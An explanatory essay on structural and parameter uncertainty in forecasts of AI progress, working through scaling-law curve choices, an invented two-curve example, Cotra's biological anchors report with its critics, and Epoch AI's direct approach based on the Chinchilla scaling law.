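# Structural uncertainty in forecasts of AI progress

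## What structural uncertainty is in a forecast of AI progress

Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of a model, meaning which quantities it contains and what equations link them. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers put into a model whose form the modeller takes as given. Epidemiologists, economists and energy planners deal with both, as do people who forecast AI progress. Many AI forecasters project the resources that go into AI, such as computing power and research effort, and then use an assumed relationship to estimate what level of ability those resources will produce and when.

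Forecasts of AI progress often estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted the review and the researchers checked it. It places the central estimates of compute-based models in the 2030s, while a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for a related milestone. A gap like this can come from putting different numbers into similar reasoning or from using reasoning with a different structure, and the dates alone do not show which.

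### From spending to a date

Forecasts of AI progress commonly have four steps. They estimate compute from spending and hardware, adjust it for algorithmic progress to get effective compute, convert effective compute into capability, and find the date when capability reaches a threshold. Each step requires a choice of mathematical form as well as numbers.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. In *GATE*, an economic model of automation from the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) convert money to compute starting from the price of one chip. An Nvidia H100, the leading training chip when they wrote, cost about $30,000 and could perform roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, or about 10^18 FLOP a year for each dollar. These numbers are parameters,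 and the rule for scaling them up is the model's form. For small orders, twice the money buys twice the compute. At the scale of the whole world's chip supply, Erdil and colleagues assume that each further unit costs more than the last, because factories and supply chains take time to expand. A forecaster who divides a trillion-dollar budget by today's chip price assumes instead that the price stays constant, perhaps without noticing. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. A forecaster who extends that trend has to choose a growth rate, which is a parameter, and also assumes a form in which growth continues at a constant rate.

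Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Erdil and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given score on a benchmark (a standard test) halves every 9 to 16 months. If it halves every 12 months, a training run of 10^26 FLOP two years from now would count as 4 × 10^26 FLOP at today's efficiency. The multiplier is convenient, but it relies on the strong assumption that every algorithmic advance is equivalent to extra hardware. Some advances only reduce the compute needed for known tasks, while others make possible tasks that the old methods could not have done with any amount of compute. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that because their model combines training compute and algorithmic progress into one index, automation could come earlier or later than it projects.

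The link comes next, and it usually begins with a scaling law, a fitted equation that predicts a model's training loss (the error that training minimises) from its size, data or compute. The typical form is a power law, in which each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about the same fraction. Forecasts are meant to describe what AI can do, so a second curve has to convert loss into a measure of capability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) converts loss into scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, using a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs steeply and flattens again. No model in its dataset scored above 80%, so the curve beyond that score is extrapolation. The paper also considers tasks with several steps that must all succeed, and raises the one-step score to the power of the number of steps. By this calculation, a system that gets 90% of single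 steps right completes ten in a row only about 35% of the time. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the scaling law and the sigmoid and still disagree widely about capability, because one is thinking of single questions and the other of projects with many steps.

The right functional form may also depend on the kind of training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) studies reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. It fits the share of problems solved as a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, with a parameter for the ceiling that performance approaches. Work on pre-training, the earlier stage, typically fits a power law instead. The sigmoid fits were more stable when they excluded the very early, low-compute part of training. Excluding it is sensible, and is another decision made before estimating any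 parameters.

Some researchers estimate capability from test results instead of loss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assume that a model's score rises roughly in a straight line with its capability and levels off where the test is too hard or too easy. They use a sigmoid to smooth the two corners. They also represent everything a model can do with a single number. They state that this simplification is false, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It worked fairly well, in that the resulting rankings, which cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks, broadly match users' experience.

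*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of forecasting benchmark scores on the same 38 language models. Each method started from either training compute or release date. It then predicted the score directly or through an intermediate measure, which was either a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers or a summary score extracted from many benchmarks. The researchers fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones. On a scale where a perfect score is 1, the typical error ranged from 0.082 (release date, through the summary score) to 0.197 (compute, through users' votes), so the structure alone more than doubled the error. The ranking of the methods is less reliable, because only frontier models counted towards the error and there were few of them. All six methods also ended in a sigmoid,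 so the comparison could not show whether a sigmoid was the right shape.

The last step is the threshold, which forecasters may state as an amount of compute, a benchmark score, or a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The number of hours required is a parameter, but the choice of hours over test scores is structural, and so is the belief that a system past the threshold will have the ability the forecast is about. Some models set the threshold by the computing power of the human brain, and Sarma and colleagues call the step from there to AGI "assumed rather than demonstrated". Definitions can also move dates a long way. The survey that gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour.

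### What varying the inputs can reveal

*The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a glossary for health researchers (Porgo, Norris and colleagues, 2019), defines a parameter as a quantity that describes how a model's variables relate to one another. Modellers choose a parameter's value from theory, take it from earlier studies or fit it to data. In each case, they will want to know how much the model's result depends on that value.

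Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or assumptions to see how much its result changes. The simplest version changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. This is easy to follow but can mislead when inputs interact, so modellers also vary inputs together. For example, if compute growth and algorithmic progress both slow down, the forecast date moves back by more than the sum of the two separate delays, because neither can compensate for the other.

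A Monte Carlo simulation does this on a large scale. The modeller gives each uncertain input a distribution. A computer then draws a random value from each distribution, runs the model and records the date, usually thousands of times. The recorded dates form the forecast, and the modeller can read a median or a 90% interval from them.

Even within a fixed structure, setting the width of an interval takes judgement. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts the number of leading AI models to 2028 with 90% intervals, and its inputs are uncertain enough to justify wide ones. One input, the share of compute that goes to the largest model, fell from 0.46 in 2020 to 0.1 in 2024. Often only six data points are available for setting an interval's width. For the growth of the total compute stock, two sources of evidence disagreed, and the authors weighted them subjectively.

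A Monte Carlo run samples only the possibilities that its equations allow. If the equations make capability a straight line in some quantity, every one of ten thousand draws is a straight line. An illustrative forecast by Ho and colleagues has this limitation. They extend the frontier's recent growth of 0.55 capability units a year to October 2028 and convert the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even this wide interval assumes that the trend stays straight. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive and warn that it does not account for what drives the trend.

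### An invented example with two curves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems trained with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP score 20, 40 and 60 on a benchmark. A forecaster wants to know when a system will score 98. Training compute is 10^26 FLOP today, and the forecaster thinks it will grow by a factor of 3 to 5 each year. For simplicity, assume that algorithms do not improve.

The obvious move is to draw a straight line. With x for the base-ten logarithm of compute, the line is

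score = 20 + 20(x − 24),

and it fits all three points exactly. A different forecaster remembers that the test has a maximum score of 100 and prefers a logistic curve, the standard kind of sigmoid:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.896(x − 25.5))).

This one is centred at 10^25.5 FLOP and has a slope of 0.896 per factor of ten. It misses each of the three data points by about one point or less, well within the noise of most benchmarks.

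Each forecaster finds a date by solving the equation for the compute at which the score reaches the threshold, then dividing its distance from 10^26 FLOP, in factors of ten, by the yearly growth in the same unit. Growth of 3 times a year is 0.477 factors of ten, and growth of 5 times a year is 0.699. The line reaches 98 at 10^27.9 FLOP, 1.9 factors of ten above 10^26. The logistic curve reaches 98 at 10^29.84 FLOP, which is 3.84 factors of ten above 10^26 and about 88 times the compute at which the line does.

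| | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | 20, 40, 60 | 20.7, 39.0, 61.0 |
| Years until a score of 80 | 1.4 to 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Years until a score of 98 | 2.7 to 4.0 | 5.5 to 8.1 |

For a score of 98, the two ranges of dates do not overlap. If the forecaster with the line runs a Monte Carlo simulation with a million draws of compute growth between threefold and fivefold a year, no date will be later than 4.0 years, while the logistic curve gives 5.5 years at the earliest. For the logistic curve to give a date of 4.0 years, compute would have to grow more than ninefold a year, far outside the range that either forecaster believes. Varying compute growth under one curve therefore doesn't show a forecaster what the other curve would predict.

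The quality of the fit doesn't reveal the structural uncertainty. The line passes through every point, so the usual statistical formula for the error in its slope gives zero. Waiting for more data helps only a little. At 10^27 FLOP, ten times the largest system so far, the line predicts 80 and the logistic curve predicts 79.3, so the forecasters could wait between 1.4 and 2.1 years for that result and find that it fits both predictions. The curves separate only beyond that point, and at 10^28 FLOP they predict 100 and 90.4.

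This is also why the table includes a score of 80. At that score, the choice of curve shifts the forecast by about a month, and uncertainty about compute growth matters far more. Even within one model, structural uncertainty grows as the threshold gets farther from the data, and it is especially large when the threshold is close to a ceiling.

Without a cap, the line would soon predict impossible scores above 100. Capping it at 100 fixes this and leaves the dates exactly the same. The capped line is also close to what Ho and colleagues first assumed, before they smoothed the corners.

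A modeller who has thought of both curves can include them in one simulation and choose one at random for each draw. The output then has two peaks, with nothing between 4.0 and 5.5 years. Uncertainty about which curve is right becomes uncertainty about a parameter, the probability of each curve, which the three scores do very little to settle. The border between parameter and structural uncertainty therefore depends partly on how large a model one writes down. Even a larger model will leave out some possibilities. For example, Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark can keep scores from ever reaching 100%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 95 fits the three invented scores about as well as the one with a ceiling of 100, but it never reaches 98.

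Health economists have met the same difficulty. *Strategies to identify individuals with monogenic diabetes*, an economic evaluation, dropped its planned probabilistic analysis on the grounds that it could not fully capture important structural uncertainties in the model and would therefore mislead. It varied inputs one at a time instead. This approach still depends on the model's structure, but it avoids putting a precise-looking probability on the result. Erdil and colleagues similarly write that sensitivity analysis across plausible parameter values "cannot fully address" the deeper limits in how their own model represents AI development.

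### The structural choices in AI forecasts

Energy modellers, who also forecast decades ahead, have been criticised for treating uncertainty too narrowly, as uncertainty about parameters alone. In *The state of macro-energy systems research*, Moglen, Chawla and colleagues (2023) say that structural uncertainty covers the boundary of an analysis, the abstractions used to represent a complex reality, and how the parts of a system interact. A few choices of this kind recur in forecasts of AI progress.

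The shape of the curve determines the forecast beyond the last data point, and real measurements, like the invented ones, can fit several shapes. The driving variable is whatever progress is assumed to follow, such as calendar time or compute, and the choice matters once the two stop rising together. The threshold is the measurable achievement that counts as the arrival of the AI being forecast. Feedback from AI to research could speed up progress, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a basic tension between how much AI can contribute and how much more effort each field needs just to maintain its pace. The forecast also depends on what the model leaves out. *GATE* has no term for training data, and it acknowledges that its dates could be too early if data run short while compute stays plentiful.

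## The biological anchors report and its weighted compute requirements

One of these choices, the threshold, is the main subject of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety. Cotra wanted to know when someone would first be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because nobody knew how much compute that would take, she derived six estimates from facts about biology, which she called anchors, and gave each one a probability. She forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

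### Six estimates of the compute required

The calculation starts with the human brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had estimated that it does between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's explanation of the report for general readers on Astral Codex Ten, derives the middle of that range from the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. There are about 10^15 of them, each passes a signal about once a second, and a signal is worth about one FLOP. Cotra then compared evolved systems with their engineered counterparts and decided that an AI would need about ten times the brain's compute, or 10^16 FLOP per second.

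That is the compute needed to run the system, and training it takes far more. Cotra estimated that a network of this size would have roughly 10^15 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Scaling laws from earlier projects suggested that training it would take about 10^30 FLOP multiplied by a factor for the "horizon", which is how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. The horizon is about a second for playing a slot machine and may be ten years for founding a company. Cotra was unsure which horizon human-level work requires, so she made three hypotheses, with horizons of roughly minutes, hours and years. Each step to a longer horizon multiplies the training compute by about a thousand.

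Her other three hypotheses do not rely on scaling a brain-sized network. The lifetime hypothesis treats childhood as a training run. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP per second for the roughly 10^9 seconds before adulthood does 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's training took. Cotra's median is much higher, at 10^28 FLOP, mostly because she assumed that a machine would need about a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime. The genome hypothesis treats the 7.5 × 10^8 bytes of human DNA as the network's parameters and assumes a long horizon, because a genome can't be tested until it has grown into an animal. The evolution hypothesis adds up the computation in every nervous system that has ever existed. Multiplying 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal gives 10^41 FLOP. The animal count and the rate per animal are for nematodes (tiny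 worms), because all other animals together barely change the total.

The table below gives Cotra's weights and medians. The last two columns give her assumptions about how quickly better algorithms would reduce each requirement, and by how much in total.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | about 100-fold |
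| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | about 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | about 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | about 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | about 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | about 100,000-fold |
| None of these | 10% | | | |

The last row is for the possibility that all six estimates are far too low, as Epoch AI explains in a summary of the report.

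### Turning a requirement into a date

Cotra projected how much compute the largest training run could use each year. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, and she expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the most expensive run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of a country's GDP.

The medium-horizon hypothesis, which has the largest weight, shows how these projections produce a date. In 2025 a dollar buys four times as much as in 2020, so $1 billion pays for 4 × 10^26 FLOP. With spending doubling every two years and prices halving every 2.5, affordable compute then grows 1.87-fold a year. Meanwhile the requirement halves every two years, and by 2040 it has used up its full thousandfold reduction and stands at 3 × 10^31. Affordable compute reaches that level 18 years after 2025, in 2043. (This simplified version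 ignores the limit on spending, which would add about a year.)

Each hypothesis also has a wide distribution around its median. To get a forecast for year t, Cotra in effect computed

P(transformative AI by t) = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(requirementᵢ ÷ reductionᵢ(t) ≤ affordable compute(t)),

where wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis i. The 10% for "none of these" has no requirement attached, so it adds nothing to the sum. That is one reason why the overall median, 2052, is later than the medium-horizon date. The long-horizon and evolution hypotheses, whose requirements are thousands or millions of times higher, are another.

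The biological anchors report is an early and unusually explicit treatment of structural uncertainty. Cotra combined rival accounts of what training involves into one forecast, weighting each by how plausible she found it, which is a form of model averaging. Her median compute estimates under these accounts span thirteen orders of magnitude. Anyone who disagreed with the weights could change them in a public spreadsheet.

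All six hypotheses estimate the same term in the formula. They all assume that some fixed amount of compute would have been enough with the methods of 2020, and that better algorithms reduce this amount at a steady rate until they reach a limit. The 10% for "none of these" covers only the case in which the amount is larger than expected. The report gives no weight to a world in which compute is plentiful but something else is missing, or in which a new method suddenly makes the old requirement irrelevant. Cotra did distinguish incremental progress from breakthroughs that make an "impossible" task feasible, but she based her halving times on evidence about incremental progress.

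### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, attacked the method in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. His first example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, when computers would match the brain's processing power. Computers reached Moravec's figure in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra could reply that Moravec left out the compute needed for training. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the mistake went deeper. He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will be able to draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy differently. His objection to comparing their computation was that "an unknown key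 does not open an unknown lock", since we don't know how either the brain or a future AI turns computation into intelligence.

If Yudkowsky is right that the anchors are irrelevant, using six instead of one does not help, because their weighted average is also irrelevant, however wide its distribution.

The best defence of the anchors is that comparing natural and artificial systems gives roughly the right result in a few cases where the answer is known. A commenter makes this argument under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a later post by Yudkowsky. The method works only if the gap between nature's products and human ones is about the same size in different fields at a given time. The commenter calls the existing support, an eight-page document, "very small and fragile", and would want more examples, a fixed rule for choosing what to measure, and a check that the pattern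 also held in 1950 or 2000. The commenter still considers the anchors the least bad method available. The commenter's account of the evidence seems fair, and it is a reason to use the anchors loosely.

Yudkowsky also objected to the assumption that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed. If they halve it every two or three years, then old algorithms should match new ones with modestly more compute. A researcher using only pre-2017 techniques should have been able to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice the compute. Someone using the techniques of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. Yudkowsky thought both claims were absurd.

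Alexander reports a comparison of old and new chess programs by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner did, which looks like the kind of discount Cotra assumed. But the old software would have needed so much compute to reach the standard of 2015 that scaling it up was basically impossible. The same twenty years of progress therefore saved vastly different amounts of compute depending on the target. A single discount rate works well for things that old methods could already do, which don't include transformative AI.

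Yudkowsky also thought the forecast was too late, because researchers would look for new methods and a new method would probably reduce the compute AI needed. But deep learning might fail, and its replacement might take decades or need even more compute. There was precedent for forecasting AI too early, as Moravec had done. Alexander returned to the dispute four years later in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He judged that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared and that deep learning had progressed faster than Cotra expected. On this account, Yudkowsky was right that the forecast was too late, but not for the reason he stressed.

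### What nostalgebraist thought drove the result

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model rested on the assumption that Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer hardware, would continue indefinitely. If it does, there will eventually be enough compute for anything, including a rerun of evolution, and the discussion of anchors matters much less than it appears to.

The arithmetic partly supports him. At the rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, the ratio of affordable compute to the medium-horizon requirement grows about 2.6-fold a year. Raising the requirement a thousandfold, the difference between one horizon and the next, delays the date by only about seven years, as long as neither spending nor algorithms have reached their limits. A change in the growth rate, by contrast, affects every year of the projection. Alexander reports that removing every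 anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. Cotra put most of her effort into estimating the requirement, although the forecast can tolerate much larger errors there than in the growth rates.

Nostalgebraist mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Cotra had written that she spent less time on it than on the other three main components of her model, and her estimate came mostly from one paper about image classifiers. Alexander never accepted the complaint about Moore's law, which he considers one background assumption among many. But he concedes the broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers, and that the number that mattered here turned out to be algorithmic progress.

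### Whether the method can still give bounds

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticism. He says in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, which they almost certainly won't. It also acts as if compute were the only major obstacle, which is probably false. Unlike a climate model, which includes each major factor that affects temperature, the anchors leave out factors that are already known and almost certain to matter. He made a similar point in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, writing that most of Yudkowsky's critique targets assumptions about AI development that the report explicitly does not make.

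What the method can do, Karnofsky argues, is show which forecasts would be surprising. By 2060, people should be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone could reasonably think necessary, and by 2100 even the computation of evolution. He therefore gave these probabilities, with the range of other people's estimates that he could sympathise with:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
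|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

A bound is a weaker claim than a median, so it should tolerate more error in the model, but how much depends on which shared assumption fails. Suppose no amount of compute would be enough, because some crucial tasks take years and nobody can build training environments for them. Affordable compute could then pass all six requirements without producing transformative AI, so the high probability for 2100 would lose its support, while the 50% limit for 2036 would be unaffected. Suppose instead that a new method reduces the requirement a millionfold in one year. Transformative AI would then come sooner, so the claim about 2100 would survive, but the 50% limit for 2036 would have no basis.

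The evolution hypothesis is the natural candidate for an upper limit on the compute required, since evolution did produce human intelligence. But Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is not a firm limit, because it counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Rerunning evolution would also require compute to simulate the animals' environment.

Karnofsky also supports the bounds by arguing that 40 or 80 years is a long time for a well-funded field to overcome whatever obstacles remain. This is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the anchors. Once the shared assumptions are in doubt, the bounds depend mostly on this informal judgement, and Karnofsky himself presents the method as something to combine with informal reasoning.

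### Which growth rates were too low

In 2025 John Crox used data from Epoch AI to compare the inputs of Tom Davidson's 2023 model with what had happened since. Davidson had reused Cotra's compute requirement and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Alexander says that most of Crox's criticisms apply to Cotra's report too. In Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson were impressively close on spending and the price of compute, despite how much spending has grown. They had not accounted for companies training their largest models for longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%, or threefold.

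Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute, this made effective compute grow about 10.7-fold a year. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which is also his figure for the actual growth in physical compute. Crox gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's original model and about 12-fold for the updated trend. On either set of figures, the forecasts of annual growth were too low by a factor of three to five.

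Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Alexander thinks the adjustment went in the wrong direction. Matching AlexNet had become easy, with few improvements left to find, and later research found much faster progress on hard tasks. Even without the adjustment, a 16-month halving time is only a 1.7-fold gain a year.

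Better data existed a few years later, though they are far from precise. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A halving time of 22 months is still a little faster than Cotra's fastest assumption, and one of 2 months would cut the compute needed 64-fold each year.

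Cotra had provided tools for testing the inputs, and Alexander used them in 2022. He shortened the halving time for algorithms to 1.5 years, slowed the fall in compute prices, cut the limit on spending to a tenth, lowered economic growth and changed the weights. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes made little difference. Several of them had pushed the median in opposite directions, so the test did not isolate the effect of algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster, made a related criticism that Cotra had used a very wide distribution for compute requirements but single fixed values for the halving times. He thought that giving the halving times distributions that changed over time would have made the forecast properly wide.

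### Inputs or structure

Nobody can yet say how wrong the forecast date was, because transformative AI has not arrived. But Crox could check the forecast growth rates, and they proved wrong, which makes a median in the 2050s look too late.

Alexander attributes the error in Cotra's forecast to its inputs. Effective compute turned out to be a useful measure, progress was fairly smooth, and Crox's update of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. He thinks correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. If he is right, the lesson is mainly about parameters, and forecasters should put distributions on the rates and run a formal sensitivity analysis.

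However, Cotra assumed that better algorithms could reduce the medium-horizon requirement by a factor of 1,000 at most. At a threefold gain a year, they would reach that limit by 2026. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for the medium-horizon median with different rates, and assumes no further algorithmic gains once the limit is reached. "Corrected" means that algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 and affordable compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025.

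| Rates | With the 1,000-fold limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's original rates | 2043 | 2042 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2043 | 2032 |
| Compute corrected | 2035 | 2035 |
| Both corrected | 2034 | 2030 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress changes nothing if the limit stays, because the original rate would have reached the limit by 2040 anyway. Getting the eleven-year improvement that Alexander has in mind also requires dropping the assumption that algorithmic progress soon runs out. The size of the limit is a parameter, but whether a limit exists is a matter of the curve's shape.

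The commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* blames the structure more directly and thinks the dates were too late mainly because the model left out AI that speeds up research before it becomes transformative. Davidson's version added this feedback, and by Alexander's account the median moved from 2053 to 2043. Alexander replies that AI had barely begun to accelerate its own development by early 2026, so feedback cannot explain why growth from 2020 to 2025 was so fast. Both views can be right, because feedback that starts in the late 2020s would not affect the growth rates Crox checked but could still bring the final date forward by years.

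Crox's date of 2030 also supports the original structure less than it seems to. He made two changes to Davidson's model, which in his account had originally given 2040. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy to late 2034. He then cut the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, assuming that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he admits is hard to support with evidence. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. The date of 2030 is his average over three scenarios: a central one that gives 2027 or 2028, an aggressive one that gives 2026 and a conservative one that gives 2035. Roughly half of the shift from 2040 to 2028 therefore came from correcting the growth rates, and the rest came from basing the compute requirement on what existing systems can do instead of on the brain.

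## Epoch's direct approach, which reads capability from a scaling law

A scaling law offers another way to estimate the compute requirement without reference to the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, developed this method at Epoch AI, which calls it the direct approach. They objected that the biological anchors had too many free variables and made no predictions about anything short of human-level AI, so nobody could test them before AI reached that level. They instead start from the loss, which developers measure in every training run, and estimate how low it must fall before a model can do a scientist's work.

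### From loss to a scientific paper

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Its loss is its average surprise at the token that actually comes next, measured here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. No model could remove all of this surprise, because people don't write predictably. The unavoidable part is the entropy of human text. The rest, called the KL divergence, measures how far the model's predictions are from the real pattern of human writing:

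loss = entropy of human text + KL divergence.

The KL divergence is also roughly how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge who knows both probability distributions exactly and is trying to tell whether a human or the model wrote the text.

To predict the loss, Barnett and Besiroglu used an equation that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had fitted to more than 400 training runs in 2022. It is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model that DeepMind then trained:

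L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which L approaches as N and D grow without limit. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because the data is finite. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The direct approach takes E to be the entropy of human text, so the last two terms together are the KL divergence.

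Chinchilla itself has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens for each, or 1.4 trillion. With DeepMind's constants (E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849), its loss should be

1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921,

which leaves a gap of 0.227 nats per token above E. Suppose an ideal judge starts undecided and reads until 90% sure, which means odds of 9 to 1. Those odds take ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence. The average is 1.76, because in a tenth of cases the evidence misleads the judge into the wrong answer. Dividing 1.76 by 0.227 gives about 8 tokens, so an ideal judge would usually catch Chinchilla within a sentence.

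Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge learns more slowly from each token than an ideal judge, by a constant "slowdown" factor, and so needs more text. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which turns the argument into a forecast, uses a median of 53 for this factor, taken from a poll of the institute's staff. At that value, Chinchilla would fool a human expert for about 410 tokens, or 300 words.

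An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu infer that a model is at least as competent as a scientist if experts can read that much of its output without being able to tell it from the scientist's. They then work backward from this threshold to the training compute it requires. With a slowdown of 53, 5,600 tokens for the experts correspond to 105 for the ideal judge, so the gap must shrink to 0.0167 nats. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the combination of N and D that reaches this gap with the least compute takes about 10^31 FLOP. That is roughly a million times the largest training run of early 2023.

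Barnett and Besiroglu present such figures as an upper bound because an AI might do excellent science without writing like a scientist, just as a program can play superb Go in a style no human would use. To turn this bound into a central estimate, Epoch AI moved its distribution of compute requirements two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. A requirement of 10^32 FLOP therefore became 10^30, a hundredfold reduction based on judgement. The model compares the adjusted distribution with projected effective compute in each year, much as Cotra's did, and gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

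### What the argument takes as given

Under the power law, small reductions in the gap require large increases in compute. With DeepMind's constants, halving the gap takes about 88 times the compute, and fooling the judge for ten times as long takes nearly 3 million times. The paper-length threshold requires a model with 9 × 10^13 parameters trained on 2 × 10^16 tokens. The largest models in DeepMind's experiments had about 16 billion parameters, and the largest datasets had 500 billion tokens. The threshold requires 200 million times as much compute as a run combining the two. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the functional form may be wrong, and that the law describes only the model and dataset DeepMind studied, which was internet text, not scientific papers.

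The forecast assumes that the irreducible loss, E, equals the entropy of human text. E then cancels out of the calculation, leaving only the two fractions to determine the gap, so changing E alone would not change the forecast. But the fit shows only the level that one family of models seems to approach, and a better predictor might go lower. Suppose the true entropy is 0.03 nats below E, which is about the standard error of Epoch's later estimate. A gap of 0.03 would then remain however large the model grew, and the median human judge would notice it after about 3,100 tokens, little more than half a paper, so the requirement would be infinite. If the true entropy is slightly above E, models will reach it much sooner than the equation implies.

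The approach also infers competence from indistinguishable text. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), an early review, gives programming as an example where convincing output would be sufficient, though not necessary, to show the ability. Code can be tested by running it. A scientific paper, though, reports experiments, and a model could describe experiments that nobody carried out. Barnett and Besiroglu partly guard against this by allowing the judge to be arbitrarily strong, with special tools and unlimited time, since a judge who could repeat the experiments would be hard to fool with invented results.

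However, a judge that strong would not have a slowdown of 53. For an ideal judge, with a slowdown of 1, the same paper-length threshold would take about 10^42 FLOP, ten times Cotra's median for rerunning evolution. The forecast's requirement is reachable because it assumes a judge who misses about 98% of the evidence, and fooling such a judge is much weaker proof of competence. This seems the most serious problem with the argument, since the assumption that makes the date earlier also weakens the case that AI would be competent by then.

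Treating the slowdown as a constant factor is also a structural assumption. It implies that people would eventually notice every kind of difference if they read enough. But they may spot clumsy wording quickly and never notice a subtle error in reasoning, in which case no single factor would describe the slowdown.

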